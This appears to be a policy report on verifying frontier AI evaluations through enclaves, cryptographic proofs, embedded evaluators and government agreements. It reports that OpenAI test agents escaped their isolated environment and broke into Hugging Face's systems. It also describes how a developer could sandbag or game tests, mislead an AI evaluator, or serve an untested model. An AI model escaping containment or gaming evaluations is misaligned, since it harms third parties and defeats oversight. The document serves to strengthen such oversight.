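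The formula also covers only companies that weigh profit against penalties. It leaves out foreign intelligence services, which have no enclave business to lose, and hackers, who don't need a company's consent.

Still, the formula doesn't show that Alder should refuse. Alder probably already keeps its weights on cloud machines to serve customers, and the same incentives protect them there. If Alder already trusts the cloud company with the weights, a few extra hours in an enclave may add very little risk.

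### What gets out, and what Wren can't do

Even a perfect enclave has to release a result. A score from 0 to 200 contains less than eight bits of information, about as much as one typed character, so it can't reveal any useful part of the weights. But each run releases more information. Alder could submit many slightly different versions of its model, keep those that scored lower, and gradually train a model to fail Wren's test without seeing a question. Wren should therefore limit the number of runs.

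Information can also leak by routes other than the result. Trask and colleagues warn that when a model runs on many GPUs, the timing of messages between them could reveal facts about its design. Sometimes the result itself needs to be kept secret. Stephenson and colleagues give the example of the Manhattan Project, where merely learning that a controlled chain reaction had worked would have steered rival programmes away from dead ends.

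The enclave creates a new problem for Alder because it hides Wren's behaviour as well as its questions. If full answers go back to Wren, a dishonest Wren employee could ask the model without safeguards for almost anything, and Alder would have no record of it. Alder could insist that only scores leave the enclave, or that a filter inside it block requests outside the agreed subject, but either restriction would make the test less informative.

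Evaluators also learn a lot by following up on unexpected answers, which is slow if both sides must approve every new piece of code. At the pace of the 2024 trial, ten follow-ups would take about four and a half hours of meetings. Alder and Wren could avoid this for ordinary questions by approving a chat program once and letting Wren type whatever it liked. Work on the model's internals is harder to approve in advance, because Wren doesn't know which values it will need to inspect and Alder doesn't know what they would reveal.

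### An evaluator that forgets

One way around this is to keep the evaluator inside the enclave permanently. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, October 2025) studies the general idea. Game theorists usually assume that players remember everything they have seen. Schlegel and Sun imagine a pill that lets a player forget chosen information but still remember taking the pill. The other players can see the player take it.

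One illustration of the disclosure paradox is a spy who wants to sell a list of American agents' names to the KGB. With a pill that erased his memory of the list, the buyer could read it and commit to forgetting it if he decided not to buy. People can't do this, but a copy of an AI model can come close. An enclave can start a fresh copy, show it the secret, release only its decision and delete the rest.

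Wren could send an AI evaluator into an enclave that holds Alder's model weights, training records and in-house test results. The evaluator could follow up on anything suspicious and report only whether the model was above or below an agreed danger threshold. This is more flexible than a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a chosen statement and reveals nothing else. Stephenson and colleagues explain the difference with a buyer who receives proof that an item can lift 10,000 pounds, assumes it is a forklift and ends up with an elephant. A buyer who could inspect the item wouldn't need to know in advance which questions to ask.

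Nobody can check the evaluator's reasoning after it has been erased. AI investigators can miss hidden behaviour, as the AuditBench experiment showed, so one verdict shouldn't settle whether a model is safe. Alder could also plant text in its documents to mislead the evaluator. Wren could send in several different evaluators and compare their verdicts, but the strongest ones would probably be models belonging to Alder's competitors, and those companies would then have to trust the enclave with their own weights.

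Mistakes also do more harm here than in a sale. Stephenson and colleagues allow for errors by the buyer's agent, but give it a fixed budget to limit how much it can overpay. No similar cap exists for the harm from wrongly declaring a dangerous model safe.

Agents also need to recognize when they are in an enclave. An agent guarding Alder's training methods should answer the evaluator fully in a genuine enclave and say very little anywhere else. *Security awareness in LLM agents*, from March 2026, tested whether language models do this. The researchers gave ten models the role of an inventor's agent answering a buyer's questions about ten inventions. They varied the information each model had about its surroundings and ran each combination five times, for 2,000 runs in total. Another model scored how much each answer gave away, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything.

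| What the agent learned | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It was not in an enclave | 0.303 |
| It was in an enclave | 0.445 |
| It was in an enclave, and the attestation check passed | 0.468 |
| It was in an enclave, but the attestation check failed | 0.091 |

All ten models disclosed less after a failed check. A passed check had mixed effects. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, but GPT-4o's fell by 0.53. The rise from 0.303 to 0.445 is more worrying because a single unsupported sentence produced it, and a dishonest buyer could write the same sentence.

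None of the models was in an enclave, and the "attestation" was only a tool that returned true or false, so distrusting it was arguably sensible. A better-designed system wouldn't leave this judgement to the agent. Alder's staff could verify the attestation themselves, with ordinary software, before sending the agent any secrets. The agent would still need instructions to speak freely, and these may not be enough. The same researchers had earlier let AI players of the board game Diplomacy negotiate in simulated enclaves, expecting more alliances, but the players exchanged fewer messages and formed fewer and weaker alliances than without the protection.

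## Cryptographic proofs of an evaluation result

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Unlike an enclave, it doesn't require trust in a chip maker or in whoever holds the machine. Alder could run a test alone, on its own computers, and still give outsiders good reason to believe the score.

Suppose Ann has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that they differ. Ben puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Ann tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and she would have about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, Ben is confident that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

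Ben can't pass his confidence on to a third person, who would have to trust that he and Ann hadn't agreed on the swaps beforehand. A published test score needs a proof that anyone can check. Most research on cryptographic proofs for AI models uses zkSNARKs, which are short files that meet this need. The prover still has to answer random challenges, but it computes them by hashing its own earlier statements, so it has almost no chance of getting challenges that would let it cheat.

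To prove a calculation, the prover writes every step as whole numbers linked by equations. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, give an equation for rounding. To prove that *b* is *a*/*c* rounded to the nearest whole number, the prover must find a remainder *r* such that

2*a* + *c* = 2*cb* + *r*, with 0 ≤ *r* < 2*c*.

For 17/5, the correct answer of 3 gives a remainder of 9, which is allowed because it is below 10. Claiming 4 would require a remainder of −1, and claiming 2 would require 19, neither of which is allowed. The proof system then encodes all the numbers so that one false entry changes the encoding almost everywhere, and a few random checks will find it. A language model performs billions of such steps for every word, so the proofs take a lot of computation.

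### Proving a score

Tobin South and colleagues set out a procedure for model evaluations in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. For Alder, it would work like this:

1. Alder publishes a commitment to its weights, which is a hash that no other weights will match.
2. Alder runs the test in the ordinary way and saves the questions and answers.
3. For each answer, Alder computes a proof that the committed weights produce it from that question. This is the slow step, and Alder can do it later.
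4. Alder publishes all the individual proofs, or a further proof that covers only the total score.
5. Anyone can check the result without the weights.

Publishing the individual proofs reveals the answers, which would be unacceptable for a test about viruses. Proving only the total score avoids this, but the proof must then cover the marking too. That is simple for multiple-choice questions but much harder when marking requires running code the model wrote.

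The largest language model in the experiments was a version of nanoGPT with 250,000 parameters. Proving one token took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) and needed a 219-gigabyte key. Checking the proof took under three seconds. At 46 minutes per token, proving 200 one-token answers in sequence would take more than six days, and proving 200 answers of 500 tokens would take almost nine years.

ZkAudit, a system by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, also proves facts about training. A developer commits to its training data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. An auditor can then submit any function of the data and weights, and the developer returns the answer with a proof that it is correct. For example, an auditor could ask how many drawings similar to GPT-4's unicorn were in its training data without seeing the data.

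ZkAudit worked on small image classifiers and film recommenders. Proving one training step on one image took 47.5 to 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision. Checking whether a set of 1,020 flower photographs contained a copyright holder's images cost $108. The most expensive audit cost $8,456 because it involved training a recommender twice to see how a change would affect its suggestions. ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture and doesn't protect against someone planting harmful examples in the training data.

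Proofs of training have since fallen behind proofs of answers. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports the computing resources needed to prove training for language models of up to 13 billion parameters, but it gets these figures by adding up measurements of separate operations instead of proving a complete training run.

### How large a model can anyone prove?

By late 2026, the largest model with a published proving speed seems to have been Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with about 400 billion parameters, 1.6 million times as many as nanoGPT had in the 2024 experiment. A team from Anthropic, the Swiss university EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare built the proving system, FlashProve, and announced it in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026).

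FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second on one H100 chip. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that proving takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and that the one previous proof of Llama 4 Maverick needed 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and that checking each proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor.

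If Wren's test were multiple-choice and each question filled FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens, proving all 200 answers would take about half an hour on one chip. Checking the proofs one after another would take almost an hour. Alder could save time by committing to every answer and then proving only 30 that Wren picks at random. If Alder had faked 20 of the 200 answers, checking those 30 would have about a 97% chance of catching at least one fake.

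A test of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, far beyond FlashProve's limit. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes other restrictions. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the model's most likely next one. An optional setting checks a whole reply by a looser standard, but it doesn't verify the random sampling that models normally use to choose tokens.

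Solberg's own system, Sable, proves complete replies, including the sampling, and handles up to 16,384 tokens. Proving 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds for one of its largest models, which have about 32 billion parameters. However, Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights. Sable suits open models, whose weights are already public.

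Both systems also produce proofs about a slightly different model from the one customers use. Models normally run on rounded decimal numbers, and the results can vary with the hardware and the number of requests processed at once. FlashProve and Sable replace this arithmetic with whole numbers that always give the same result. In two sets of text, FlashProve's most likely next token differed from the ordinary model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. These differences may affect test scores less than the figures suggest, since two of Sable's whole-number models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

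Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, is no longer a frontier model. Companies rarely publish the size of their best models, so outsiders can't say exactly how much further the method must scale. Closing the remaining gap for short questions looks like a matter of engineering and money, but no published system comes close to handling long tests in which a model uses tools.

### Hiding the test as well

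These proofs protect Alder's secrets but not Wren's. Alder has to run the model on Wren's questions to produce the proof, so Alder sees all of them. ZkAudit has the same problem. If Wren asked whether its questions had leaked into the training data, it would have to give Alder the questions to search for.

Secure multiparty computation lets two or more parties calculate a result together without showing each other their inputs. Alder might split a weight of 7 into 52 and −45, keep one number and send Wren the other. Neither number alone reveals the weight if Alder chooses the split at random. Wren splits its questions in the same way. Each side can add its own pieces privately, but they usually have to exchange messages to multiply, and running a language model takes a very large number of multiplications.

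Cheaper versions assume that everyone follows the rules, which is a poor assumption for an audit. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that training an eight-layer image classifier with a version secure against cheating might require sending up to 5 petabytes of data, costing $450,000 in cloud fees. Running a test takes much less computation than training, but a frontier model is vastly larger than that classifier.

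Homomorphic encryption is another option. Wren would encrypt its questions, Alder would run the model on the encrypted text without being able to read it, and only Wren could decrypt the answers. The company Belfort offers a preview of this for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Belfort's *Current limitations* lists a maximum of 128 tokens for the prompt and 513 for the prompt and answer together, which might be enough for some of Wren's questions. But encryption alone doesn't stop Alder from running a weaker model.

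| Method | What the parties have to trust | Cost so far | Who can read the questions | Can outsiders check the score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the proving software | 70 to 95 times normal GPU time with FlashProve | Evaluator and developer | Yes |
| Multiparty computation | That the parties follow the rules, unless they use a costlier version | Very heavy network traffic | Evaluator | Not normally |
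| Homomorphic encryption | That the developer runs the right model | Practical only for short requests to small models | Evaluator | Not normally |
| Enclave | The chip maker and whoever holds the machine | A few per cent, if the model fits on one machine | Evaluator, unless the protection fails | Yes, if they trust the attestation |

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits that must not depend on trusting hardware, and enclaves when the parties are willing to trust it. Of the four methods, only an enclave could run Wren's secret test on a large model today while hiding the questions from Alder.

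Alder and Wren could also produce a zero-knowledge proof inside an enclave. An attacker who broke the enclave might steal the questions or the weights, but couldn't forge a score. This would be worth the expense mainly when a third party, such as a government, had to rely on the result.

### Comparing warheads without seeing inside them

Arms control inspections pose a similar problem. A country that agrees to dismantle a nuclear warhead must convince inspectors that the object is genuine without revealing its design. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a zero-knowledge protocol for this in 2014. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) demonstrated such a protocol experimentally.

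*ZKPs* (2020), a review of zero-knowledge methods, explains the protocol with radiographic film. The inspectors first need a template, a warhead they already believe is real, perhaps because they picked it at random from a deployed missile. The country secretly exposes two films with the inverse of the template's image and seals them in boxes. The inspectors choose which film goes behind the template and which behind the warhead they are testing, and then radiation passes through both objects.

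Suppose the template lets through 30 units of radiation at one spot. The country has already exposed that spot to 70 units, so the total is 100. The total is also 100 everywhere else on the film, so a genuine warhead produces a flat grey image that reveals nothing about its shape. A fake that lets through 45 units would produce 115 at that spot, and the inspectors would see a mark.

The country could cheat by preparing one film to match the fake. But it doesn't know where the inspectors will put that film, and half the time they will put it behind the template, where it will show a pattern. After ten independent tests, the chance of escaping detection is less than one in a thousand.

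The protocol and a proof about an AI model both require the party with the secret to commit before it knows what the other side will check. The inspector learns a conclusion but not the evidence for it. The methods have also begun to overlap. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) presents a prototype that uses zkSNARKs to track warheads under a treaty.

The comparison is less useful for judging whether a model is safe. Warhead inspectors only check whether two objects are the same. Wren has no template of a safe model, and each new frontier model is meant to differ from the ones before it. Checking whether two models are identical is also easy, since copies of a file have the same hash. And a developer can delete one copy of a dangerous model and keep another, whereas dismantling a warhead removes it from the arsenal.

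### What a proved score leaves open

A proof can establish that a model scored 20 out of 200 even if the test was useless. South and colleagues warn that a developer could train a model to do well on a particular benchmark, prove the score honestly and serve that same model to customers. Every check would pass. If the test measures danger, Alder could instead train its model to fail Wren's questions and then prove the low score.

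A proof also doesn't show whether the tester tried hard enough. Che and colleagues found that a little further training can bring out knowledge that the best prompts miss, so a developer could truthfully prove a low score obtained by prompting alone. Wren could ask for proof of the score after fine-tuning and proof that the fine-tuned model came from the committed one. But that would require proofs of training, the least developed part of the field.

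Developers could also choose which scores to prove, or repeat one test until random variation produced a low score. An advance agreement listing every test that Alder must report could prevent selective reporting. Sable partly addresses repeated runs because its random choices depend on a number that the client supplies.

A developer might also serve a different model from the one it tested. South and colleagues imagine a company that trains a model to be safe, which somewhat reduces its performance, publishes the safety results and then serves the version without that training. They suggest that users challenge the company to prove that particular answers came from the tested model. Because users make these challenges after receiving the answers, the company can't use the tested model only when it expects a check. If it had used another model for 1% of its answers, 300 random challenges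 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of those answers.

A later proof shows only that the committed model could have given the answer, not that it did so at the time. That is usually enough, because a different model would rarely write exactly the same long reply. Someone has to pay for challenges, though, and South and colleagues propose rewarding users whose challenges expose cheating.

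Some checks need less computation than a full proof, but each has a drawback. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that takes milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof of Llama-2-7B. The developer commits to all the intermediate values and then reveals a random selection of them, but it must also reveal some of the weights.

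*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) checks random pieces of the calculation without replacing the ordinary decimal arithmetic. The commitment covers the weights, the hidden instructions and the sampling rule. Including the instructions is valuable because changing them can alter a model's behaviour as much as changing the model itself. But at the default setting, a provider could skip almost half of the computation and still pass. Reducing that tolerance to 10% would make the proof take about 6.6 times as much work. Song has demonstrated the method mostly on small models.

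All of these remedies depend on someone outside the company receiving an answer and questioning it. A developer that used a more dangerous model only for its own research would have no customers to challenge its answers. Constantin reports that regulators could use FlashProve to check that a provider's chips were serving approved models, but they would first need to know which chips the company had and what else was running on them.

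## Evaluators who work inside the company

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside the company, usually in its offices. They have access like an employee's, which brings them closer to the developer's secrets than enclaves or cryptographic proofs would, but the developer controls what they take away. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how this could work.

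They argue that giving evaluators access on-site can be safer for the developer than giving them the same access remotely. An evaluator who works remotely needs passwords that give access over the internet, so a hacker who breaks into the evaluator's network may reach the model too. An evaluator in Alder's office can use a machine that Alder manages.

Developers also use their most capable models to write code, run experiments and help train other models. The risks depend on what each AI agent has permission to do, whether monitoring software covers its work, and how staff respond to warnings. Alder could build a copy of these systems for Wren to test remotely, but Wren would struggle to check that the copy matched the originals, which change constantly. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could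 not have caught several recent incidents, because the trouble began much earlier in development.

Evaluators on site can also follow up more quickly than they could in an enclave. They can walk over to the engineer who built a system and ask why it behaves as it does.

The arrangement protects Wren's secrets much less. If Wren's specialists typed their 200 virus questions into one of Alder's laptops, Alder could read them all. Embedding is therefore better suited to inspecting the developer's systems and records than to running a secret test, which would still need something like an enclave.

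### The first two engagements

In March 2026, METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer, at Anthropic. The second took place at OpenAI that summer, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR worked there with Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might misbehave.

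| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Date | March 2026 | July and August 2026 |
| Purpose | To look for weaknesses in the monitoring of internal AI agents | To investigate how the agents behaved during the incident |
| Outsiders on site | One | Three |
| Time on site | Three weeks | Six days over three visits, instead of the two days planned |
| Access | Some of the live monitoring systems | About 1,300 records of agents' work, more than 70,000 of their messages and files, and answers from staff |
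| Main limits | Covered only part of the monitoring; no firm plan for a follow-up | No way to query the model involved; no direct access to infrastructure data; some records missing |

The two were about the same size, at roughly 15 person-days for Anthropic and no more than 18 for OpenAI.

METR's evaluator at Anthropic found several weaknesses that the company hadn't known about, and Anthropic fixed one of them within 24 hours. METR called one of the weaknesses "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This is good evidence that evaluators working inside a company can find problems that remote testing would miss. But it comes from one person at one company, and nobody gave a remote tester the same task for comparison.

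The OpenAI investigation grew because the evaluators kept reporting what they lacked. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the evaluators' first private report raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, and the company invited them back to clarify. Their second report noted that the records were incomplete, so OpenAI invited them back again and supplied a fuller set. Charnock and colleagues report that an estimated 10% of the agents' activity was still missing from the transcripts.

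The three evaluators also had far more material than they could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. OpenAI supplied the computing credits for this free, worth about $400,000. The agreed scope left out OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for preventing a repeat. The evaluators could therefore tell the public a lot about what the agents under investigation had done, but not whether OpenAI was handling the problem well.

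Charnock and colleagues conclude that assessments should be continuous, because a visit with a fixed end date can finish before the evaluators have answered their questions, and its findings go out of date as the company changes its systems. They suggest regular visits without a fixed length if there are too few evaluators for continuous assessment, plus extra visits after serious incidents.

### What the companies promised and what they set up

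In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He promised an outside team ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's risk-assessment staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access on September 12. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea, which is a much weaker commitment.

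Anthropic began to carry out its promise on October 15. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic supplied their equipment and workspace. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture as evaluators, and in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

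OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on November 16:

- Apollo Research is to place six people inside the company for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the aim as finding out whether models try to subvert the training and controls meant to keep them, or their successors, in line.
- METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The two have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.
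- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, is to help monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce, which has published its own proposals for embedded evaluations, is the fourth.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements and the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI offers evaluators "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs, which is narrower than an employee's access. An employee who gets suspicious can often look around, while an outsider with a fixed list of resources has to ask, and so reveals the suspicion to the company. Still, METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is studying, and no law forced OpenAI to allow any of this.

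By early December, METR had listed on its website an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October and a test of OpenAI's internal monitoring. Only Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have hosted embedded evaluators by then. It was too early to judge whether evaluators would find more during the longer arrangements than they had during the short visits. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), written before Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, warned that embedding might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight in decisions.

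### Which leak does each control address?

Suppose Wren sends two specialists to work in Alder's offices for three months. Alder might begin by checking their backgrounds, to lower the chance of letting in a spy. Charnock and colleagues describe a range of further precautions, each of which deals with a different kind of leak:

- Company laptops keep Alder's files off the specialists' own machines and its passwords off Wren's network. In US government facilities for highly classified material, visitors have to hand over their personal devices.
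- Least privilege means giving people only the permissions their task requires. If one specialist is dishonest, or someone steals her password, the damage stops at the systems she was studying.
- Escorts and separate rooms guard against accidents, such as overhearing a conversation about the next model or seeing a plan on a whiteboard.
- Logging doesn't stop a leak, but Alder can use the logs to notice someone opening files outside the agreed scope and cut off their access. They also help to trace a leak afterwards.
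- Screening of notes catches secrets that the specialists write down, by mistake or on purpose. Secure facilities for research on confidential health data already check material before it leaves.
- Confidentiality agreements cover what the specialists say and write once they have left the building, though they are hard to enforce.
- Cooling-off periods stop the specialists from taking a job with one of Alder's competitors while their knowledge is fresh.

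Charnock and colleagues reconcile least privilege with the promise of employee-like access by matching evaluators' permissions to those of Alder staff who do similar work, such as its risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. They also want Alder to grant requests for more information by default and to explain any refusal. This is a sensible compromise, though evaluators would still see about as much as a senior employee does, which at a frontier developer is a great deal.

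The controls can also damage the assessment. If Alder reads every page of the specialists' notes, it learns what they suspect before they have finished checking, and they may write less freely. A neutral third party could hold the notes instead. Engineers may also be less frank about a weakness when an escort is listening.

Courts can also force the disclosure of confidential material, which no laptop policy would prevent. In 2020, a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a report that a security consultant had written about a data breach. Someone suing Alder might demand Wren's records in the same way. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators agree in advance to warn the developer of any such demand, where the law allows, and to ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential.

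### Knowledge that leaves in someone's head

Most of these controls act on things Alder can search, lock or count. They do little to protect tacit knowledge, the know-how people pick up by watching and talking and rarely write down. Charnock and colleagues give as examples how engineers approach security problems, improve the performance of AI agents and understand the weaknesses of existing systems.

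Say one of Wren's specialists sits in on a meeting where Alder's engineers mention that they abandoned a training method after months of work. She doesn't write this down, because the method is unrelated to her work. Two years later, at another company, she advises a colleague against using it. She may not remember where she got the idea. Alder's logs contain nothing unusual, and the notes it screened don't mention the method. The advice may breach her confidentiality agreement, but Alder will probably never hear of it.

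Alder could keep her out of meetings and let her speak only to approved staff, but conversation is one of the main reasons for having evaluators on site. Charnock and colleagues expect staff to know about undocumented practices and gaps, and note that employees may tell visitors about concerns they haven't raised with management. Controls strict enough to stop know-how from spreading would also stop evaluators from hearing about such problems.

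Under OpenAI's terms, Apollo can't publish information it got from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo's staff still remember what they were told, even when they can't publish it.

Cooling-off periods are the only control on the list that deals directly with what evaluators remember, and they work by giving that knowledge time to become outdated. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, developers will need only about 35% as much after a year. By then, a trick that saved Alder half its computing power would give a competitor much less of an advantage, unless the competitor could combine it with its own improvements. Other knowledge lasts longer. For example, knowledge of a weakness in Alder's security remains useful to an attacker until Alder fixes it.

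Like Casper and colleagues, Charnock and colleagues think that outsiders under strong restrictions could be less of a risk than the developer's own staff. The comparison is fair for someone changing jobs, but a cooling-off period before taking a new job doesn't help when an evaluator's next client is a competitor. METR's team began work at Anthropic in October, and METR signed an agreement with OpenAI in November. It has also worked with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Using different people for each company would reduce the risk, but it would spread a small number of experts even more thinly.

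### Inspectors in banks, nuclear plants and patent cases

Other industries have let inspectors near their secrets for decades, under specific rules that Charnock and colleagues collect.

Banking comes closest to the continuous access that Amodei promised. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, keeps examiners permanently on site at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Federal law imposes a one-year ban on certain senior examiners accepting paid work from a bank they have examined. A bank under inspection by the European Central Bank must give the inspectors secured offices and individual workstations in a lockable room. The inspectors have read-only access to the relevant systems.

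The American one-year rule is a weaker precedent for protecting secrets than it appears. It stops examiners from joining the bank they examined, so it mainly prevents them from going easy on a future employer. Alder worries that Wren's specialists will join a different AI company. An agreement would need to cover moves to other AI companies as well as to Alder.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. They see ordinary working days as well as the ones a company has prepared for. The strongest argument for continuous assessments of AI developers is that evaluators would see both too.

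International nuclear safeguards inspectors, who check that countries aren't diverting material into weapons, have much less freedom. Under the standard agreement that the International Atomic Energy Agency published in 1972, they may visit only agreed "strategic points" within the facilities a country has declared. The country can send its own representatives with them. Each inspector also needs the country's consent, partly to protect industrial secrets.

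Patent lawsuits have the tightest rules. One company may need to examine another's source code to find out whether it copied an invention, and the two are often competitors. A model order from the federal court for Northern California requires reviewers to read the code on the owner's secured computers, at the offices of the owner's lawyers. Reviewers may not take copies away, and the owner logs every inspection.

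Safeguards inspectors and patent reviewers can work within such narrow limits because they know what they are looking for. Inspectors check whether nuclear material is missing, and reviewers check whether code copies the invention described in a patent. Embedded evaluators often look for problems that nobody has yet described, so they need the freedom of a bank examiner. For a narrower question, such as whether Alder's training data contains a particular set of documents, the patent rules would work better and expose less.

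Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors also have legal authority to be on site, so a bank can't remove an examiner it dislikes. METR and Apollo have access only with the AI company's permission.

### How independent can a guest be?

Evaluators who depend on a company's invitation have reason to go easy on it. METR was unusually open about this in its report on the OpenAI incident, writing that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies". It had also worried that a harsh report would discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. METR acknowledged that these concerns affected its judgement in drafting, editing and redacting the report, though it stood by its conclusions. It had taken no payment from OpenAI, so refusing money isn't enough to free an evaluator from this pressure.

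Evaluators who share an office with the developer's staff for months tend to grow to like them, and the two groups tend to absorb the same assumptions about what is normal. The continuous access that makes an assessment more informative therefore also makes it easier for the developer to win the evaluators over, even without trying.

Critics have also questioned whether evaluators are independent to begin with. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives see the existing safety groups as too close to the top AI companies. Critics have singled out METR and others for ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has long been concerned about AI. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board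 of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended, and that METR takes no funding from frontier developers. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR.

These are real conflicts. A tie to OpenAI might make an evaluator too lenient, while a long-standing worry about AI might make one too harsh. Companies and safety officials told Curi that the field is small and that people who have worked at developers are well suited to judging their models. They are right, so a strict ban on past connections would exclude many of the people who can do the work.

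The alternatives also have problems. Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models, which would give each company's secrets to the people who could profit most from them. Large contractors such as Booz Allen already evaluate AI systems for clients and have fewer ties to the safety movement, but a contractor may hope to win other business from the companies it examines. Goodfire's work at OpenAI raises a similar question. Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down.

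Charnock and colleagues propose several remedies, which work on different sources of bias:

- Evaluators would disclose their financial, professional and personal ties, so that readers could allow for them. Audit firms in the US have to do this in writing before they accept a client and every year afterwards.
- A cooling-off period before evaluators could join the company they assessed would weaken the temptation to please a future employer.
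- Regular rotation would move people on before they became too comfortable. Where evaluators are too few to rotate, colleagues who don't work at the developer could review the findings.
- Developers would not tie payment to the result, and evaluators would have no significant commercial ties to them.
- A promise not to sue over good-faith testing within the agreed scope would make evaluators less likely to soften a report out of fear.

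Anthropic has adopted part of this list. It says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is hard to achieve fully for a team that works in Anthropic's offices, on its equipment and with its models.

Rotation also conflicts with the controls on leaks. If Wren replaces its two specialists every six months, eight people rather than two will have learned Alder's methods after two years. Disclosure doesn't spread the methods to more people, so it should probably come first. It would also address some of the complaints about METR better than an argument over who belongs to which movement.

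None of the listed remedies removes the host's power to end the arrangement. A multi-year contract that Alder could cancel only for stated reasons would weaken that power. So would a right for Wren to take serious concerns to Alder's board and, in extreme cases, to a government, as Charnock and colleagues recommend. That right would give Wren an alternative to publishing an unwelcome finding and risking its invitation. Charnock and colleagues expect some developers to be less willing to host evaluators who can go to the authorities, and as long as hosting is voluntary, a developer with something to hide can decline.

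## Voluntary testing agreements with governments

In the United States and Britain, government evaluators have also depended mainly on developers' consent, but they can offer developers more than private evaluators can. Developers give them early access to models, often with safeguards reduced or removed. In return, the evaluators provide specialist staff, tests based on classified knowledge, and the credibility of an examiner that doesn't need the company's business.

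Classified knowledge is the hardest of these to get elsewhere. If Alder's model describes a way to build a nuclear weapon, Alder's staff can't tell whether the description is right, and the people who could tell them mostly work for governments. For this reason, Anthropic needed the NNSA's help with its nuclear classifier. The same is partly true of hacking, since intelligence agencies know of unpublished attacks.

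Governments also have interests that Wren doesn't. They buy AI systems, they want their own country's companies to beat foreign competitors, and their intelligence services may want to use the abilities that government evaluators measure.

### The American agreements

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first American agreements in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI and then CAISSI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements gave the government access to major new models before and after release. They did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover the other frontier developers.

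The Trump administration renegotiated both agreements to match instructions from the commerce secretary and its AI plan. In May 2026, a spokesperson described them as "ongoing" under updated memoranda of understanding, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Such memoranda normally state the parties' intentions without legally binding them, so either side could probably withdraw.

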